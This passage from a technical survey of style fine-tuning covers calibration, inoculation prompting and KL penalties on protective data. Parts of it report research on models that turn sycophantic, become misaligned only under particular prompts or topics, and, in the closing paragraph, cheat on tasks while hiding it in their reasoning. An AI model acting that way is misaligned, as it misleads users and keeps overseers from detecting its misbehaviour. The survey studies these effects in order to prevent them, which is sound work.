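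The ranking got worse in 112 combinations and better in 104, and most of the statistically significant changes (47 of 90) were improvements. SFT therefore doesn't reliably damage this kind of confidence, but it makes measurements taken before training useless. Part of the change comes from comparing against a model that hasn't yet learned the task and so produces a different kind of text. Between the end of the first pass through the data and the end of training, the ranking worsened in 110 combinations, but only two of these changes were significant.

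The direction of the errors was more consistent. Confidence scores based on token probability tended to rise during training even when the outputs did not improve. By the end of training, 51% of Llama's reading comprehension answers had gained confidence and lost quality, while only 12% had done the opposite. Scores based on agreement between repeated answers tended towards underconfidence. There were exceptions, such as the small model Flan-T5, whose token probabilities became underconfident on 80% of translations.

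One cause is that SFT raises the probability of text that resembles the training examples, whether or not it is correct. The researchers found a small but significant link between a test question's similarity to the training data and the model's confidence in its answer. They were teaching tasks rather than styles, but the same logic suggests that after training on terse or warm examples, a high average token probability may partly reflect how well an answer fits the style. Measuring confidence only on the tokens that carry the answer, such as a name or a number, should reduce this problem.

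### Does longer reasoning improve calibration?

Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about how reasoning affects calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Each model answered a question and then placed its confidence in one of ten ranges. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings, including some in which they were less accurate than the chat models.

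Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that reasoning worsened calibration. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate panel and asked it to guess how much confidence the scientists had attached to each, from low to very high. The model's guesses were 6% too confident on average without reasoning and 21.3% too confident with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, a difference of three points could be due to chance, but the larger swings probably aren't.

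Yoon and colleagues measured calibration in the usual sense, by asking models how likely their own answers were to be right, whereas Lacombe and colleagues asked a model to predict other people's judgement of the evidence for a claim. That task depends heavily on knowing the literature. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 88.3% of the labels right, perhaps because a search can turn up the labelled sentence itself. Lacombe and colleagues tested longer budgets on only one model.

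On the narrower question of forced length, the two results are compatible. When Yoon and colleagues made a model continue by adding "Wait" to the end of its reasoning, calibration didn't reliably improve. What the reasoning contains seems to matter more than how long it is. They tested this by having GPT-4.1 edit the reasoning of one model, a 32B version of Qwen trained on R1's outputs, and then asking that model for its answer and confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

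| Reasoning | Accuracy | ECE, in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 4.2 | 0.782 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" or "maybe" | 72.6% | 10.9 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 16.1 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 15.0 | 0.689 |

Removing the hedges is strictly a style change, and it more than doubled the calibration error while accuracy did not change. The model then almost always stated its confidence as either 95% or 65%. It was overconfident, but the two levels still separated right answers from wrong ones, which explains the higher AUROC. Cutting the passages where the model considered another answer did more harm, leaving calibration no better than with no reasoning.

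No training took place here, and a model trained to reason without hedges might learn to register doubt in some other way. Still, the result suggests that length penalties and phrase bans aimed at reasoning could harm calibration. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* found that a model could do without most of its "wait" and "hmm" with little loss of accuracy, but a loss of calibration wouldn't show up in accuracy scores.

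### Phrases that go with high confidence

Hedging words can accompany higher model confidence. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning from nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions and used regression to find phrases that predict the probability of the chosen option. In the Qwen version of R1, certain phrases containing "perhaps" or "hmm" were associated with higher confidence, while phrases about double-checking or making a mistake were associated with lower confidence.

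Ozaki and colleagues then prompted each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly tied to high confidence. ECE fell in seven of the nine models, but the results don't support, for every model, their conclusion that suppressing such phrases improves calibration without hurting performance. The Llama version of R1 had the largest improvement in ECE, from 24.5 points to 7.9, but its accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.1%, close to guessing on questions with four or five options, and its Brier score got worse. Its ECE was low mainly because it gave low probabilities to answers that were usually wrong.

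The reverse test raises more doubt about whether the phrases cause overconfidence. Telling models to use them should have made the models more overconfident, but ECE fell in five of the nine. Any unusual instruction about wording may disrupt a model's reasoning enough to change its confidence. The phrases are a useful sign of overconfidence, but these results are weak evidence that they cause it, and even weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer trained a model not to use them.

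### A length constraint tested directly

The training runs in Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, do test a style constraint, with everything else in the training held fixed. StartLux models choose between listed options and give a probability for each, sometimes after reasoning. In the RL stage, the reward was

reward = score after reasoning − score before reasoning − 0.0001 · (tokens beyond the budget)

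The score measures the quality of the model's probabilities, much as the Brier score does, so all of these runs rewarded calibration to some extent. Runs on the 4B model differed only in the length budget. The table gives ECE for the probabilities read after reasoning. "Pair accuracy" comes from DecisionPivot, a test of rule-following and calculation in which the model must correctly answer both cases in a nearly identical pair.

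| 4B model | Mean reasoning, tokens | Accuracy | ECE, in points | ECE after temperature scaling | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1,140 | 74.4% | 9.0 | 3.1 | 60.4% |
| No length penalty | 1,186 | 74.5% | 9.4 | 2.7 | 61.7% |
| Budget of 3,072 | 722 | 74.8% | 8.1 | 3.2 | 59.9% |
| Budget of 2,048 | 677 | 74.3% | 8.1 | 2.6 | 59.2% |
| Budget of 512 | 511 | 74.6% | 6.3 | 2.4 | 52.9% |

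The tightest budget cut ECE by about a third compared with no penalty. It didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary questions, but accuracy on DecisionPivot fell by 8.8 points. Some of the improvement in ECE may come from more traces finishing their reasoning, because 8% hit the 4,096-token limit without a penalty and fewer than 1% did under any of the budgets. But the two looser budgets also prevented nearly all of these cutoffs and reduced ECE much less, so brevity itself probably helped.

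A developer could also have achieved this gain in calibration with temperature scaling, a one-line correction that divides all the logits by a single number, fitted on separate questions, and changes no answers. After temperature scaling, the errors were between 2.4 and 3.2 points, with no clear order. The short budget improved calibration only slightly and made multi-step calculation noticeably worse. The 9B and 27B models started with errors of about 3 points, and RL with a length penalty changed those errors little.

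Zhuang and colleagues measured expected calibration error on questions like those in training, where accuracy held up. If training a model to give shorter answers makes it fail at long calculations, the model may well be overconfident on them, so calibration needs testing on hard tasks too.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Temperature scaling works well because the reward gap between answers grows roughly in step with the model's original preference. In the two-answer example, with a reward for correctness and β at 0.13, training raises the model's probability for an answer that is right 60% of the time to 87%, and for one that is right 80% of the time to 99.7%. Dividing the logits by 4.7 nearly corrects both, bringing them back to 60% and 78%. If the reward gap were 1.5β for every question, no single temperature would fit, since the 60% answer would need 4.7 and the 80% answer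 only 2.1.

The correction adjusts only the model's probabilities, not what it writes. It can also fail when a product selects among answers. In another StartLux experiment, a 9B model that checks answers was right 92% of the time when it gave a confidence of 80% to 90%. When it picked the best of 32 candidates, answers with the same confidence were right only 78% of the time, because picking the highest score favours answers the checker has overrated.

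### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues repaired the calibration of models already trained with DPO or RLHF. Their theory divides models into two regimes, using the accuracy of the most accurate model with no calibration error as the threshold. Models below the threshold are in the "calibratable" regime and can, in principle, become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Models above it are in the "non-calibratable" regime, where reducing calibration error requires giving up some accuracy.

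The boundary is hard to use because nobody knows where it lies for a given model, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't be a strict mathematical limit on ECE, because a model could have zero ECE at any level of accuracy by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, like the model above that always gives 60% confidence. The regimes are better read as a description of what fine-tuning tends to achieve.

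For the calibratable regime, they simply trained the models on 3,000 exam questions with the correct letter as the answer. To push accuracy further, they also trained on the text of the questions and added an error penalty:

1. Sort the training questions into ten bins by the model's highest probability.
2. Work out the accuracy in each bin.
3. Penalise the squared difference between the model's confidence on a question and the accuracy of its bin, train, and repeat.

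They tested each model on held-out questions from the same datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a science exam that wasn't in the training data. These are the figures for a version of Llama-3.1-8B:

| | ECE, same datasets | Accuracy, same datasets | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 19.5 | 62.3% | 12.1 | 78.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 11.3 | 62.3% | 6.8 | 78.1% |
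| Answers only, no error penalty | 2.4 | 64.1% | 6.9 | 80.0% |
| Questions and answers, with penalty | 9.0 | 83.4% | 8.1 | 79.9% |

The version without the penalty had the best calibration. Xiao and colleagues say that adding the penalty to that version made little difference, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training on exam questions. The penalty matters when training aims to maximize accuracy. Without it, the model trained on whole questions reached about 90% accuracy but was poorly calibrated. A model trained with the penalty alone had almost no expected calibration error (ECE), but its accuracy was 25%, equivalent to random guessing. Accuracy rose 21 points on the training datasets but only 2 points on ARC-Challenge, so little of the gain was general ability.

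On that new exam, temperature scaling did as well as fine-tuning for this Llama model and slightly better for Vicuna-7B, but much worse for Olmo 2 and Mistral. The fine-tuned models also did about as well as the originals in chat, where the versions trained on answers alone won between 46% and 62% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. This suggests that a developer could train on a few thousand such questions after style training without undoing the style, though the experiment measured confidence only on multiple-choice questions and didn't measure style.

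### Rewarding honest confidence

RL can train stated confidence directly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a method called RLCR, which subtracts the Brier loss from the reward for a correct answer:

reward = z − (c − z)²

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 for stating 60% confidence and 0.6 − 0.33 = 0.27 for stating 90%. At every level of accuracy, the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. That reward is p² for an answer that is right with probability p, so the model can't gain by giving bad answers and stating low confidence in them. Adding a bonus for style doesn't change the best confidence to state, provided that the bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence. A reward for sounding decisive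 would depend on it.

In practice, the method improves calibration less than it should in theory. Wang and colleagues found that three reasoning models put fewer than 5% of their answers below 50% confidence before training. RL learns only from what a model writes, so the training signal for a confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. A value that appears in 1% of answers gets at most a hundredth of the available signal. In their run with Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve, which means the model's average confidence got closer to its accuracy but the model got no better at telling which answers were likely to be wrong. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

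Their remedy is a round of SFT before RL. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 60% of the attempts succeed, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, which still averages 60%. The training data contain equal numbers of examples at each target, and the model learns to imitate only the reasoning that led to correct answers. Wang and colleagues report that this improved ECE and AUROC with five RL methods, while accuracy stayed similar. Because the examples are the model's own text, the approach should also avoid the losses that come from copying another model's way of reasoning.

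### Merging with an earlier model

Hu and colleagues tried something simpler still, which was to blend the weights of the base model and the finished chatbot. In its plainest form,

merged weights = (1 − λ) · base + λ · chatbot

Merging the chatbot with its base model needs no training, only access to both sets of weights. For Llama-3.1-8B on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, a merge at λ = 0.9 scored 51.0% with an ECE of 7.4 points. The chatbot alone scored 50.7% with an ECE of 19.8, and the base model scored 46.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best merges of the two largest Gemma 3 models were more than 4 points more accurate than the chatbots. These results are slightly inflated because the best λ was picked on the same test, but the choice didn't matter much for the larger models, and λ = 0.5 was a reasonable default across tests.

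As the base model's share grew, the merged models lost some of the benefits of post-training. They followed instructions less well and produced more toxic text. A trained style would presumably fade too. A developer who wants to keep the chatbot's other behavior intact could merge the style-trained model with the version from just before style training, and choose λ by measuring the style, accuracy and calibration of each blend. Liu and colleagues made a similar compromise when they kept only part of the weight changes from length training.

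## Keeping a style in its intended context

Developers often want a model to use a style only in certain contexts. For example, a toy shop might want its assistant to talk like a pirate only on the children's page. If all the training examples come from that page, a model that talks like a pirate everywhere fits them just as well as one that does so only there.

### Why a trained style spreads

SFT minimises the average of −log p(y|x) over the training prompts, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to other prompts. A model that uses a style everywhere can therefore have the same loss as one that uses it only in the intended context, and training tends to produce whichever is easier to reach by changing the weights. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that models generalise broadly by default, possibly because a general habit is a more stable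 solution than a conditional one.

A style trained with RL can also spread beyond its intended context. OpenAI rewarded goblin mentions only in ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. The Decoder reports that this personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest. The other third of the mentions appeared where OpenAI had not rewarded them. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's explanation that RL doesn't guarantee that a behaviour stays within the condition that produced it.

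The habit persisted in GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples with these creatures in GPT-5.5's SFT data. One model's answers probably became training examples for the next, without the personality that explained them. OpenAI therefore filtered the training data as well as removing the reward. The search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which a filter for goblins alone would have missed.

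A developer can indicate where a style should apply through the prompts in the training data, or by adding examples or a penalty that cover other contexts.

### Accounting for an unwanted trait in the prompt

When the training examples show two traits and the developer wants only one, inoculation prompting leaves the answers unchanged and adds a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait. After training, the developer removes the prompt, and most of the unwanted trait disappears.

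Tan and colleagues tested this on two features of style. They took school mathematics questions from GSM8K, rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. Then they gave the model general chat requests in place of mathematics:

| System prompt during training | Language afterwards | Capitals afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Spanish | Yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | English | Often |
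| "You always capitalize your responses." | Spanish | Almost never |

A model can learn to write English in capitals from examples that contain no English answers. The method wasn't perfectly selective, because the Spanish prompt also weakened GPT-4.1's tendency to write in capitals. Tan and colleagues could not identify why, and the effect did not appear in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

In a second experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without any system prompt, the trained model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish half had the Spanish prompt, the model reliably answered in French, and when only the French half had the French prompt, it reliably answered in Spanish. The developer could also have deleted the Spanish half, but would have lost its content. The method is more useful when both traits appear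 in the same answer and deleting one means losing the other.

Training on a narrow trait can also change a model's behavior in unrelated areas. Tan and colleagues trained models on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models sometimes gave harmful answers on other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Training on popular tastes did not cause it. Using the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the effect, even though the training answers were not malicious. Harmless-looking style data could conceivably have similar side effects.

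### Why the prompt reduces learning

The SFT loss for an answer splits into parts, each conditional on the prompt:

loss = −log p(Spanish) − log p(capitals, given Spanish) − log p(wording, given both)

Suppose the untrained model answers an English question in Spanish 0.1% of the time and in capitals 1% of the time. The loss term for Spanish is then 6.9 and the term for capitals is 4.6, so training on Spanish answers in capitals strongly increases both tendencies. If "You always speak in Spanish" is added before the question, the model might answer in Spanish 99% of the time, which reduces the Spanish term to 0.01. Each training example raises the logit for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of Spanish. This factor is 0.999 without the prompt and 0.01 with it. Training with the prompt therefore hardly changes the model's general tendency to write Spanish, while the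 push towards capitals stays the same.

If this is right, only a prompt that makes the model expect the trait should work. Tan and colleagues tested this by first training Qwen2.5-7B to write in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob." and in capitals when it was "You are Alice." They then used these system prompts as inoculation prompts. "You are Bob." held back Spanish about as well as an explicit mention of Spanish did, but "You are Alice." had a weaker effect on capitals, so a learned association does not always work.

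A separate study, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), found that prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually suppressed it better afterwards. A developer can therefore test candidate prompts before training and choose the one that draws out the behaviour most, though the relationship was noisy. Longer training sometimes weakened the protection, and the method sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

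The developer also has to know the unwanted trait in advance. This is a serious limitation for style, because the side effect is often a habit nobody was looking for, such as the clauses joined by ", which" that Kannike found.

### When every trait sticks to the prompt

Riché and Warncke (2026), two members of the team behind the Spanish experiment, later raised an objection to it in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They point out that a fixed training prompt contains a pattern that the model can associate with everything it learns. If the model learns "write in French and be playful when this sentence is present", removing the sentence removes the French along with the playfulness. They use the term conditionalisation for cases where, after training, a trait appears much more strongly with the pattern than under varied prompts without it.

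True inoculation should weaken only the unwanted trait and require a prompt about that trait, whereas conditionalisation should weaken both the wanted and unwanted traits and work with any fixed text. Riché and Warncke therefore trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about honey or the persona of a perfume designer. They also replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, which keep the meaning but remove the fixed wording.

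In some experiments, the models learned pairs of style traits, and the aim was to keep one trait in each pair and suppress the other. The data were about 10,000 general requests for the first two pairs in the table, and GSM8K mathematics questions for the Spanish and capitals pair.

| Pair (keep / suppress) | Fixed inoculation prompt | Many rephrasings |
|---|---|---|
| French / playful | Suppressed both | Restored most of the French, slightly more playful |
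| Poetic / sceptical | Suppressed both | Restored most of the poetry, slightly more sceptical |
| Spanish / capitals, either way round | Suppressed both | Restored the wanted trait and some of the unwanted one |

Irrelevant prompts also partly or completely suppressed some traits in the first two pairs, which inoculation can't explain. But with Spanish and capitals, they made both traits generalise better. In several experiments on harmful behaviour, including bad medical advice and insecure code, rephrasing undid much or all of the protection, so it is useful as a test but usually a poor remedy.

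Riché and Warncke acknowledge a weakness in the test. If an unwanted trait returns under rephrased prompts, the fixed wording may have suppressed the trait, or the rephrasings may be worse at inoculating. Most points in their plots come from a single run on a small model. They conclude that conditionalisation explains part of the published effect, that this part varies greatly in size between experiments, and that inoculation is mostly genuine where it works well.

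They also identify prompts that describe everything the data teach. For example, a system prompt asking for Spanish in capitals would make both terms of the loss small, so the model would learn neither trait. Anyone who measured only the unwanted trait would report a complete success, even though the model had also failed to learn the wanted one.

For the toy shop, though, conditionalisation is the goal. If every pirate example carries the children's page's own system prompt, the model may tie the pirate voice to that prompt, but this doesn't happen reliably. Zhao and colleagues trained their goblin habit under a single fixed prompt, and without an anchor it still spread widely to other prompts. Their training prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", may have been too ordinary to serve as a condition. A distinctive prompt might work better, but the shop would have to test the model under other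 prompts to find out.

### Adding examples from other contexts

A set of examples that all carry the same prompt contains no evidence about what should happen without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Inoculate Everything*, add that evidence. Their example is a set of French answers in capitals, from which the model should learn French but not the capitals. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, works as follows:

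1. A classifier picks out the few answers that almost certainly don't have the unwanted trait.
2. These clean answers get varied prompts that don't ask for the trait. Some prompts are neutral, some are irrelevant, and some say the reverse of the inoculation prompt.
3. All other answers, including doubtful ones, get the inoculation prompt.
4. The clean answers appear several times each, so that they make up a larger share of training.

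In the main experiments, clean answers made up 5% of the data, and repetition raised their share to 25%. With 10,000 training examples, the model saw 500 distinct clean answers five times each. The researchers tested five pairs of traits, including French with capitals and a confident tone with poetic style, and trained each model three times. On average, when prompts didn't ask for the unwanted trait, it appeared about as rarely as in a model trained only on clean data. The wanted trait was also stronger than with ordinary inoculation on the same examples.

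Pairing all the clean answers with the same neutral prompt restored much of the wanted trait but only modestly reduced the spread of the unwanted one. Varied prompts reduced that spread further, including on kinds of prompts absent from training. Repeating the clean answers also limited the spread but didn't reliably strengthen the wanted trait, which needed a larger number of distinct examples.

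If the classifier mistakenly puts an answer in capitals into the clean group, the model learns to use capitals under ordinary prompts, whereas giving a clean answer the inoculation prompt by mistake does almost no harm. A program can detect capitals or bullet points nearly perfectly, but to sort answers by tone, a developer has to rely on a model's judgement and should treat every doubtful case as unclean.

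Using the inoculation prompt still brings back the unwanted trait, which is a risk when the trait is harmful advice. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduce this risk by pairing some clean answers with the inoculation prompt, or by tying the trait to a password that the developer can block. The risk hardly matters for most styles, since a user who asks for text in capitals presumably wants it.

### A KL penalty on a small protective dataset

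The other approach specifies what should stay the same. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven ways of using a small set of protective examples, which show the behaviour that training should leave alone. One of them is an anchor penalty measured only on those examples:

loss = task loss + λ · average KL divergence on the protective examples

The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. The aim, artificial but easy to measure, was for the model to learn to give bad advice about medicine and behave well on everything else. The protective set contained about 300 helpful and harmless answers.

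Mixing these answers into the training data made the model behave slightly worse outside medicine. Giving them more weight improved its behaviour there, but the model then learned less of the task. The KL penalty used the same answers and gave a better balance between behaviour outside medicine and learning the task. DPO on pairs of good and bad answers did about as well. Azarbal and colleagues report little variation between runs in this experiment and cite an independent result on the same medical data that also favoured the KL penalty over mixing.

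A reader of their post was understandably surprised by the size of the gap. If the reference model q had written the protective answers, the average SFT loss on them for the model being trained, p, would be KL(q‖p) plus a constant, so mixing would also pull the model towards its starting point. But 300 answers are a small sample, and the model can memorise them with repeated training. Suppose the reference model would begin an answer with "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30%, and the protective example begins with "Yes". Raising "Yes" to 95% lowers the SFT loss on that token from 0.36 to 0.05 but raises KL(p‖q) from 0 to 0.20. The KL penalty compares all the probabilities at each position, so it discourages this memorising even though the SFT loss falls. If another writer supplied the answers, mixing also teaches the model that writer's habits.

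The second experiment involves something closer to a side effect of tone. Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always right, so the assistant always agreed enthusiastically.

The model improved at the task and at a related kind of arithmetic, but it also became sycophantic. It confirmed users' wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly when asked plainly. It also did this with questions about capital cities and medicine, though the effect was stronger in mathematics. The training data were consistent with both "agree when the user is right" and "agree with the user", and the model moved towards the second.

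In the protective examples, the assistant corrected users who were wrong about capital cities. A KL penalty on these examples and a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations both gave promising results. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that lies along the gradient of the protective examples, looked best. The results varied widely over six runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

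### Protection fades with distance

Protective examples worked best on subjects close to their own. In the Gemma experiment, only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject. Corrections about capital cities were too distant to prevent it. Azarbal and colleagues call their evidence on distance anecdotal, but a toy experiment also suggests that closer examples work better.

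Researchers taught a Gemma model to assign colours to points on a plane, following a rule that depended on a trigger word. The words came from seven categories, such as foods, animals and positive emotions. The researchers then trained the model on new data that reversed the colours for positive emotions only. Its accuracy on every other category fell to zero, although the new data didn't include those categories.

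Adding examples with one food word restored accuracy on that word and little else. With five words from a category, accuracy improved on the rest of the category and began to recover in others. A single example string restored much of the accuracy on random strings, which have the least in common with emotions. Negative emotions were the hardest to protect, even with more data.

So the contexts that most resemble the training context need the most protection. For the toy shop, pirate talk is more likely to turn up in a friendly message to a parent than in computer code, so the protective set should contain many friendly messages to parents. A general collection of chat answers may not include them.

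A stronger penalty improved behaviour outside the intended context but weakened learning of the task. The best of the seven methods reduced this trade-off, but none eliminated it.

### How far this applies to style

The inoculation experiments apply most directly to style, because several of them trained models to use a particular language, capital letters, or a playful or poetic tone. The comparison of the KL penalty with mixing used medical advice and sycophancy. For style, the closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose anchor largely stopped the goblin habit from spreading. No comparable experiment has tested that anchor against mixing.

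The trade-off may be milder for style. Giving bad medical advice and giving bad advice on other subjects are the same behaviour, so protecting a model's behaviour in one area interferes with training it in the other. A verbal habit is less connected to a model's general conduct, and the anchor on goblins didn't weaken the habit under its own prompt.

A KL penalty on protective answers in the old style is harder to use when the developer wants the new style everywhere, because it opposes the change in every sentence. Restricting the penalty to outputs with little room for style, such as the letters in a multiple-choice test, might not prevent errors in free text, where most warm models made more errors even though they kept their MMLU scores. It might work better to instruct the reference model to use the new style before measuring distance from it, though Azarbal and colleagues did not test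 this. The penalty would then resist changes in content but not in style, as long as the instruction itself doesn't change the content.

Their sycophancy result applies almost unchanged to style data. Friendly example conversations probably contain many users who are right, or who want only support, and few who are wrong and are kindly told so. A model trained on them could learn to agree as part of the tone, which may contribute to the link between warmth and sycophancy. Adding warm corrections of mistaken users would fill that gap in the data, if the corrections cover the subjects the model will be used for.

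### Traits that ordinary tests miss

A trait that no longer appears under ordinary prompts may still appear under particular ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. They then asked the models general questions and counted harmful answers, both without a system prompt and with one that asked for the answer as a Python string.

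| Harmful answers | No system prompt | Python-string prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Under the Python-string prompt, GPT-4o gave harmful answers about as often when 20% of its fine-tuning data was insecure code as when 90% was. Even a mixture with 5% insecure code led to some harmful answers under that prompt. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code did not remove the behaviour under code-related prompts.

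The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on data in which a fifth of the examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were ordinary ones. It gave no harmful answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the remark was about a fishing trip. The fine-tuned model scored as well as the original on TruthfulQA, so that benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

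Inoculated models behaved similarly. The inoculation prompt brought the trait back, but so did harmless prompts of similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had seen this in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code, which could still give harmful answers when prompted with "You write secure code". Training on the model's own answers and including written reasoning in the examples each reduced the problem, but neither removed it.

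These experiments used harmful data, and nobody has shown that a verbal habit stays hidden in the same way. It seems likely, since Riché and Warncke found conditional learning with French and playfulness too. Style is also easier to check, because a program can count many of its features. After training a habit out, a developer should count it again under the system prompts, formats and subjects that accompanied it in the training data. The developer should look at each group of prompts separately, since an average over all prompts can obscure a high rate in one of them.

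Training that acts on a model's written reasoning can also make a behaviour less visible without making it rarer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, terms related to cheating on tasks became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.
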